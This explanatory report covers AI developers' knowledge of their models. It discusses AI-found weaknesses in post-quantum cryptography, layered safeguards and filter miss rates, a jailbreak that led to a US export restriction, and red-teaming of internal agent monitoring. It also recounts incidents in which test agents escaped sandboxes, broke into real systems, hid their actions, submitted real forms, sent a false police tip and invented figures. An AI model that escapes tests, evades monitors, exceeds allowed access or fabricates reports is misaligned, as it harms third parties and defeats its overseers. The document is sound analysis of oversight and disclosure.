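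Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve without the key. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of the problems that protect today's internet traffic, so NIST published standards in 2024 that are meant to resist attacks by such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures.

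Anthropic had already reported in a July post that Claude Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the day after the post. Coin Insider reports that Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and that two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

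The four papers of 30 November went further. One describes how a quantum computer could, in theory, solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than by any earlier method, but only when the problems are enormous. As a toy example, if an old attack needs 2^*n* steps for a problem of size *n* and a new one needs 2^(1000 + *n*/2), the new attack is faster once *n* passes 2,000. At *n* = 200, however, it needs 2^1100 steps and the old one only 2^200.

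The real method is also useless at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, found that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The panel expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic still ranks both standards among the strongest available, but has less long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices they use. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices.

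Anthropic sent drafts of its quantum papers to independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). In between, rumours spread, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older encryption method that still protects much of the internet. On 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that no deployed system was in imminent danger, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The next day, the Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding significant findings.

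Members of Congress also seem not to have known. Hours before Anthropic published, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The executive branch had received the drafts two weeks earlier. A developer that informs "the government" may have told only one agency, and legislators can remain as uninformed as the public.

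The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who saw little reason to keep such a harmless result secret "for so long". Two weeks doesn't seem long, given that the much smaller AES result took almost a month to check. When the papers came out, human mathematicians hadn't independently checked the proofs. Anthropic supplied Lean versions, but Martin notes that only AI models had compared the formal statements in Lean with the claims in the papers. At that point the company had only a probable result, and anyone who wants developers to report findings within days should expect some to be wrong.

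Peikert argued on 20 November that the lack of information about how AI performs against widely used encryption was itself harmful, because it could push people to abandon sound schemes. He wants companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. If a strong model spends a month attacking a standard without success, that is some reason to trust the standard, but only the company knows about it unless it publishes the result. A list of failures would also save attackers some effort, but it would probably help people choosing an encryption scheme more than it would help attackers.

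The second discovery became public on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current encryption methods, but that the findings did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reports that the White House repeated this assessment on 3 December, after meeting the companies that had signed the AI accord.

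On the same day as the joint statement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency told them to remove several older methods, including some that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. Its guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened these methods, none of which is currently approved for such networks.

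The agencies probably didn't mean Anthropic's lattice papers, though Matishak and Martin found this unclear. An American official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In its guidance, the NSA also leaves the lattice standards unchanged and tells people to adopt them, which would be odd advice if lattices were the problem. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which attributes the quotation to the Financial Times.

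The public still doesn't know which companies made the discovery, which encryption method it weakens or when they told the government. Outsiders therefore can't measure the companies' lead in this case or tell whether they reported everything they found. The companies apparently came forward voluntarily, which counts in favour of the present arrangements. Withholding the details is also reasonable, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. But a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this winter has to rely on the agencies' assessment of how urgent it is.

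The NSA may also have tried to limit who works on the subject. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reports by the New York Times and the Financial Times that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before it issued the public warning. The agency reportedly wanted only small, closed teams to continue the work, in close coordination with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. The New York Times also reported that the NSA has been using AI to test encryption standards for months and keeps the results secret, so the companies may not know everything the government knows either.

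If the reports are accurate, the NSA would see much more of this research and university cryptographers would see much less. This is uncomfortable because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. For more than 25 years, people suspected that it had hidden a weakness in the "seeds", or starting values, of some widely used elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption keys. The suspicion lasted because the NSA never explained where the seeds came from. In October 2026, an internal Claude model traced the origins of five of them in less than half an hour and found no weakness, according to TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence*.

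## What developers know about their safeguards

How dangerous a model is to the public depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software, while Fable 5, which has more, went to everyone. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 did far better than the company's older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Anyone who wants to know how much Fable 5 could help a hacker therefore needs to know how often its filters fail.

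### Five layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses.

| Layer | What it does | What the developer can measure | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | How often the model refuses with all other layers switched off | Whether the finished product refuses |
| Input and output filters | Smaller AI systems block harmful requests and answers | Miss rate and false alarms on labelled examples; known ways past the filter | Their own blocked requests |
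| Account monitoring | Looks for patterns of misuse across conversations | Share of traffic covered; time until staff notice misuse | Cases the developer chooses to describe |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Watches models that work inside the company | Share of sessions covered; how many planted attacks it catches; how many alerts staff read | Almost nothing |
| Security of the model files | Protects the weights from theft | Who can copy the files; results of attempted break-ins; unrepaired weaknesses | General promises |

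A developer can measure how much each layer of safeguards contributes by switching the layers off one at a time. This matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the filters and account monitoring run on the company's servers and wouldn't constrain the thief, who could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* warns that a foreign government that stole an unreleased model could gain hacking and bioweapons capabilities beyond the best that American defenders have. Outsiders can't judge how likely such a theft is, and the developer may not notice if one happens.

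The figures that developers do publish are hard to interpret. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Neither figure measures how often the safeguards miss harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so the 5% may consist mostly of false alarms.

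Staffing figures can be just as incomplete. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether the team grew from five people to ten or from 100 to 200.

Users may not notice that a safeguard exists. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that, at launch, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some requests about building highly capable AI without telling users. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic changed the safeguard to notify users. An outsider who tested the original version on such tasks could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

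### What a 99% filter lets through

A small difference in a filter's catch rate can greatly change how many harmful requests get through. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests misses 100 a day. If the true, unpublished rate is 95%, it misses 500.

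The difference also matters for a single persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance of succeeding, someone who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against the 99% filter and a 64% chance against the 95% filter. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again. A filter could catch 99% of harmful requests on average and still fail almost every time against one technique.

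Publishing how often a filter for harmful requests activates would barely help outsiders judge how well it works. Suppose the filter screens 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and mistakenly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 1,009,800 requests a day if it catches 99% of the harmful ones and 1,009,400 if it catches 95%. An outsider who knows only that the filter blocks about 1% of requests can't tell a good filter from a much worse one.

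The developer's own knowledge is also limited. It can measure the miss rate on examples that its staff have labelled as harmful, but real attackers may write different requests. Checking real traffic is difficult because misses are rare. With the 99% filter, about one in 990,000 unblocked requests is harmful. Staff who read 10,000 unblocked requests would probably find no harmful ones with either this filter or the 95% filter. So although the developer knows the miss rate on test examples and outsiders don't, both may be partly ignorant of the miss rate in real use.

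Other layers may stop some of what the filter misses. If account monitoring independently caught nine in ten of the missed requests, 10 or 50 a day would get through instead of 100 or 500. But a disguise that gets past the filter may also get past the monitoring, and outsiders normally can't test the layers separately to find out.

### What outsiders found inside

Outsiders allowed to examine developers' safeguards closely have found weaknesses that the developers had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, American and British government testers attacked non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

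The most detailed public account of internal monitoring is *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026). David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems, and its staff answered his questions.

Rein found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some, one of them in less than 24 hours. METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Rein still suspected that about five to 20 basic weaknesses remained for agents to find. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer doesn't want), probably within days or weeks. He thought it was much less likely to catch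 any particular attack.

Rein's reassurance rested partly on the models' limitations. He gave them 32 ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would give 50%. A human specialist scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. These results date from early March 2026, and better models could make the same monitoring less safe.

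Rein, an outsider whom Anthropic had invited to examine its defences, also wrote that a substantial part of his confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked. If they always had the details, he would expect a misaligned model to get away with critical attacks.

METR reported in its list of publications in October 2026 that a later, similar examination of OpenAI also found several new weaknesses. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. If one or two people can find several new weaknesses in three weeks, a developer's own list is probably incomplete, though two examinations don't establish how common such weaknesses are.

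### The June 2026 export restriction

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted both models because officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Some of what happened is on the record, and the rest comes from leaked letters and unnamed sources, who sometimes contradict each other.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company says it also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible with every safeguard in the industry, so officials had reason to expect that some would be found.

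Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic therefore seems to have known before the White House, but probably by no more than two days, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

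Unnamed sources give two accounts of Jassy's role. Two people familiar with Amazon told Nolan that Jassy raised the jailbreak during a call officials had scheduled about something else. Politico's source said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. If Nolan's sources are right, the government learned of the jailbreak largely by chance. Amazon has not confirmed either account.

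The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first contacted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon that day. Nolan's source on Anthropic's side says the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier hint that the government saw a national security threat. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying publicly that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei reportedly argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify this, so both sides may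 be describing the same conversation.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic says that the order contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to guess at the basis for the order, which it believed was a report it had seen.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order. Its stated reason became public because Reuters saw a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak.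 It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, the government knew something about the misuse of Fable 5 that its developer didn't.

The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

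Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its products back on sale, but a government tester with Amazon's report could easily repeat the tests.

The government's evaluation is harder to assess. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department on 18 June for its technical evaluation and the factual basis of the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. This does not show how carefully the department itself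 had examined the jailbreak.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter and notes that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could check who would use it.

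For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure doesn't show what share of all harmful requests the filter catches, because it covers only one technique. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did hold this view of the old version, the case for the restriction looks weaker, but the public knows CAISI's view only from Anthropic.

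The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report any malicious activity. Anthropic has publicly promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the fixes.

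The restriction named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a reportedly leaked text cited by the America First Policy Institute. Foreign staff could therefore have used a more capable successor, and some reports suggest one finished training in late June. Anthropic's promises about jailbreaks don't close this gap. The government can't name a model in an order if it doesn't know the model exists.

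Officials soon had information about this jailbreak, but they seem to have lacked a way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic could run the relevant comparisons much faster than they could.

### Which details help an attacker

Publishing a working attack on a safeguard is dangerous until the developer has fixed the weakness, and Rein's examination shows that the danger comes from models as well as people. If a company published the design of its internal monitoring, the description could end up in the training data of the models being monitored.

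Secrecy protects some layers of safeguards better than others. Anyone with an account can look for gaps in a public product's filters, and Amazon's researchers found one within days. Outsiders can't probe internal monitoring this way, so secrecy protects it better, but the public also knows very little about it.

Sharing details with outside testers carries some risk too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

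Charnock and colleagues distinguish between methods of training a model to behave well, which generally don't reveal specific weaknesses, and the details of filters and monitors, which can. But much of what outsiders want to know about filters and monitors would not help an attacker either:

| Subject | Details that help an attacker | Facts that give little or no help |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A wording that gets through; topics the filter handles badly | Whether anyone outside the company tested the filter, and for how long |
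| Known weaknesses | Where an unrepaired weakness is and how to use it | How long the company usually takes to repair a serious one |
| Internal monitoring | Which sessions the software doesn't watch | Whether staff have ever planted attacks to test it |
| Model files | Which accounts can copy the weights | When outsiders last tried to break in |

Some facts are harder to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. The number of unrepaired weaknesses might encourage an attacker to keep looking, although Anthropic already says publicly that some jailbreaks will work on any current model. An overall miss rate would help an attacker little, but a miss rate for each subject would show where to start. A developer could give such figures to a regulator in confidence, or publish them after repairing the weaknesses. METR handled Rein's findings similarly. Anthropic received a 26-page report, the public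 got a short summary in March 2026, and METR published more detail in May.

Developers could also report how serious a weakness is without describing it. After the June restriction, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Scores can change over time. IT Brief New Zealand explains that using a jailbreak to find an undisclosed software flaw would give an attacker a lot, but finding the same flaw would add nothing once ordinary scanners can detect it. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June if someone other than the developer could have checked the scores.

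Developers can also be secretive out of embarrassment, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from caution. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may resist disclosing test results that show their safeguards to be weak. They also note that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. A duty to report only known incidents creates the same problem. A duty to state which safeguards the developer has tested, and when, would largely avoid this problem.

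## What developers know about incidents and levels of risk

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, applied for American visas and sent the police a made-up tip about a murder. Most of the affected organisations seem not to have noticed until the developer told them weeks or months later.

Such a delay has two parts, though news reports usually give it as a single number. The first part lasts until somebody at the company notices what the model did, and until then neither the company nor the people affected know about it. During the second part, the company knows and is withholding the information until it tells them.

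### The incidents and their dates

| Incident | Event | Developer discovers it | Affected party learns of it | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 23–30 July | By 9 September at the latest | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
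| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | One in May 2026, 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, led to most of the later discoveries. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out and then broke into Hugging Face. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident,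 the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. The scale of the attack emerged only on 26 August, when METR published its finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*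 (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards on its public products, which the company says would have blocked the attacks.

This search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known break-ins again, and Anthropic said in October that it had still found no others of similar severity.

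The Australian case began with a research question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

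On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on several less serious cases. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands there.

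*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a State Department official separately said an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. Press reports disagree about the year of the 19 applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026. The official apparently listed August before May, which is weak evidence for 2025.

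The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen websites. One of the websites was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description of a suspect. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it.

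Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Time to discover and time to tell

| Incident | Time to discover | Time to tell the affected party | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January break-in by Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | Anthropic |
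| Three break-ins by Claude | Up to 4 months | Unclear; the public learned within 7 days | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | Australia's Prime Minister |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | Hugging Face knew of the attack first; OpenAI admitted its role after 1 day | Hugging Face |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | Philadelphia police |
| Visa applications | 4 to 5 months for the one in May; under 2 months or about 13 months for the rest | Between 1 and 3 weeks | Anthropic and a State Department official |

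In most of these cases, the developer took much longer to discover the incident than to report it. The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip, which is accurate but doesn't separate detection time from reporting time. TRT Haber, a Turkish state news outlet, accused Anthropic of hiding the incident for more than two months, but according to the dates the police published, Anthropic knew about it for only nine days before reporting it. Reporting it immediately would have reduced the total delay only from 81 days to 72.

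The Medicare case reflects worse on the developer. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI withheld the information for at least 29 of those days, about a third. The figure could be higher, because 12 August is only the latest possible date of discovery. If an employee had already understood the incident on 20 July, OpenAI would have withheld the information for 52 days.

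Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning the agency. That was a reasonable concern, since a false alarm wastes the victim's time. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company had since learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". A brief warning in August would have let the agency close the hole a month earlier.

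A developer that reports an incident also has to reach the right person. OpenAI emailed a public address that the agency checked once a day, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. The public heard on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email, when Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York. During those two weeks, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese was right that OpenAI took too long, but his own government also kept the breach from the public for nine days after the portal went offline.

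A developer may be at fault when an incident takes a long time to discover, because it decides how closely to watch its models and how often to search its logs. Outsiders can't see these choices. Anthropic had records of the January break-in for months before anyone looked at them. Anthropic and OpenAI could have run their large searches earlier, but both started only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review.

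OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that help it review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, according to Information Age's account of the hearing. That expense makes it less surprising that such a search hadn't been done before. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, so more old cases may come out.

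Developers would discover incidents much sooner through real-time monitoring than through a later search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a new filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, the developer would learn of an attempt within minutes, and any delay after that would be in telling others. But Claude's form submissions might not have triggered the filter, because Anthropic deliberately allowed internet access in some of its tests.

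### Who noticed and who spoke

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the incident before the developer did. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their spam folder, but nothing in the tip showed that a machine had written it. A government that relied on victims to report AI incidents would probably miss most cases like these.

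Affected parties supplied much of what the public knows. Anthropic's October report did not name the State Department or most of the other affected parties, partly because some had asked it not to, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The department supplied the number of visa applications. The Philadelphia police, citing transparency, published their account before Anthropic's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

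Journalists have also reported incidents before the companies disclosed them. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, earlier press reports had revealed that OpenAI's agents were writing to outside websites in breach of safety controls. People then asked why the company hadn't disclosed this sooner. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models and a policy for publishing more.

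Those six reports show that a developer can be slow to disclose incidents even when there is no outside victim to notify. OpenAI discovered several of the cases on 25 May and published them 114 days later, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one of these, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used somebody's exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented some and attributed them to the source it was supposed to consult. OpenAI took 38 days to publish the most recent case, in which a research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work.

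Under its new policy, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve. It set no deadline for complex cases, which include those that affect outsiders. This probably explains why the Medicare breach wasn't among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian government six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* says the company promises an initial public notice in such cases "as soon as possible". Giving a victim time to repair a security hole is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

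The developers supplied all of these discovery dates, and outsiders have no independent record to check them against. The table also includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. It omits any break-in that a developer discovered but kept secret, so the true average time to disclosure could be much longer.

Rates are even harder to work out than delays. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000, but the January break-in was in a batch that this review had missed. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. To estimate a rate, an outsider would need to know how many sessions the company searched, how it searched them and how many of the known cases the search would have caught.

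The developer also decides how to interpret an incident. The Decoder reports that in July, Anthropic classified its three break-ins as operational errors rather than alignment failures, because the models reasonably believed that the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about reckless behaviour by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Somebody with only the July summary could hardly have reached the September view, which required the transcripts showing what the model did when it found signs that its targets were real.

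### How evidence becomes a rating

Developers judge how dangerous a model is from test results and incidents like these, so their judgment is limited by the evidence they have found. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into an outside organisation's system in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR, which reviewed the report, could take the incident into account. It might not have changed the assessment, since the model had been told that it was in a simulation.

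A risk rating usually starts from a threshold in the developer's safety framework. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic decided that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

CB-1 and CB-2 describe what the model can do, while the misalignment rating describes how likely harm is in practice, which depends partly on the monitoring around the model. If Anthropic switched off its monitoring, the model would still be at CB-1, but its misalignment risk might no longer be low.

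Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people, so developers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods, or trials in which people plan part of the work with and without the model. If the model does badly on these tests, the developer can argue that it is below the risk threshold. If it does well, the developer still doesn't know whether the model would help someone make an actual weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that the tests left out.

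This is why developers so often say that they "cannot rule out" a capability. Whether they can rule one out depends on the quality of their tests as well as on the model. Excellent tests would usually settle the question, but a developer with poor tests could honestly say this about almost any model.

Staff then turn the evidence into a written argument, and others check it. Anthropic (2025) had the argument in its pilot report on sabotage risk reviewed by an outside organization, METR, and by an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's claims about alignment. Anthropic published both reviews. It completed the report on 26 October 2025, 67 days after the 20 August cutoff for evidence.

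Executives make the final decision on risk ratings. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decided after an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. At both companies, then, someone responsible for the whole business also settled the rating. This doesn't mean the ratings are wrong, but a borderline result could stop a product launch, so outsiders have reason to want to see how the company handled it.

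### Two decisions about Astra

A developer can change a model's risk rating while outsiders see little of the evidence, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began to release the model with restrictions.

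The rating changed in 25 days. The model may have improved in that time, OpenAI may have run better tests on much the same model, or OpenAI may have decided to treat the same doubtful evidence more strictly. If the model improved that much in under a month, governments have very little time to react to the next such improvement. If only the tests changed, the ability may have been there in early August, when staff were already using the model. OpenAI could tell which explanation is right from the test results for each saved version of Astra, but two public statements aren't enough to tell.

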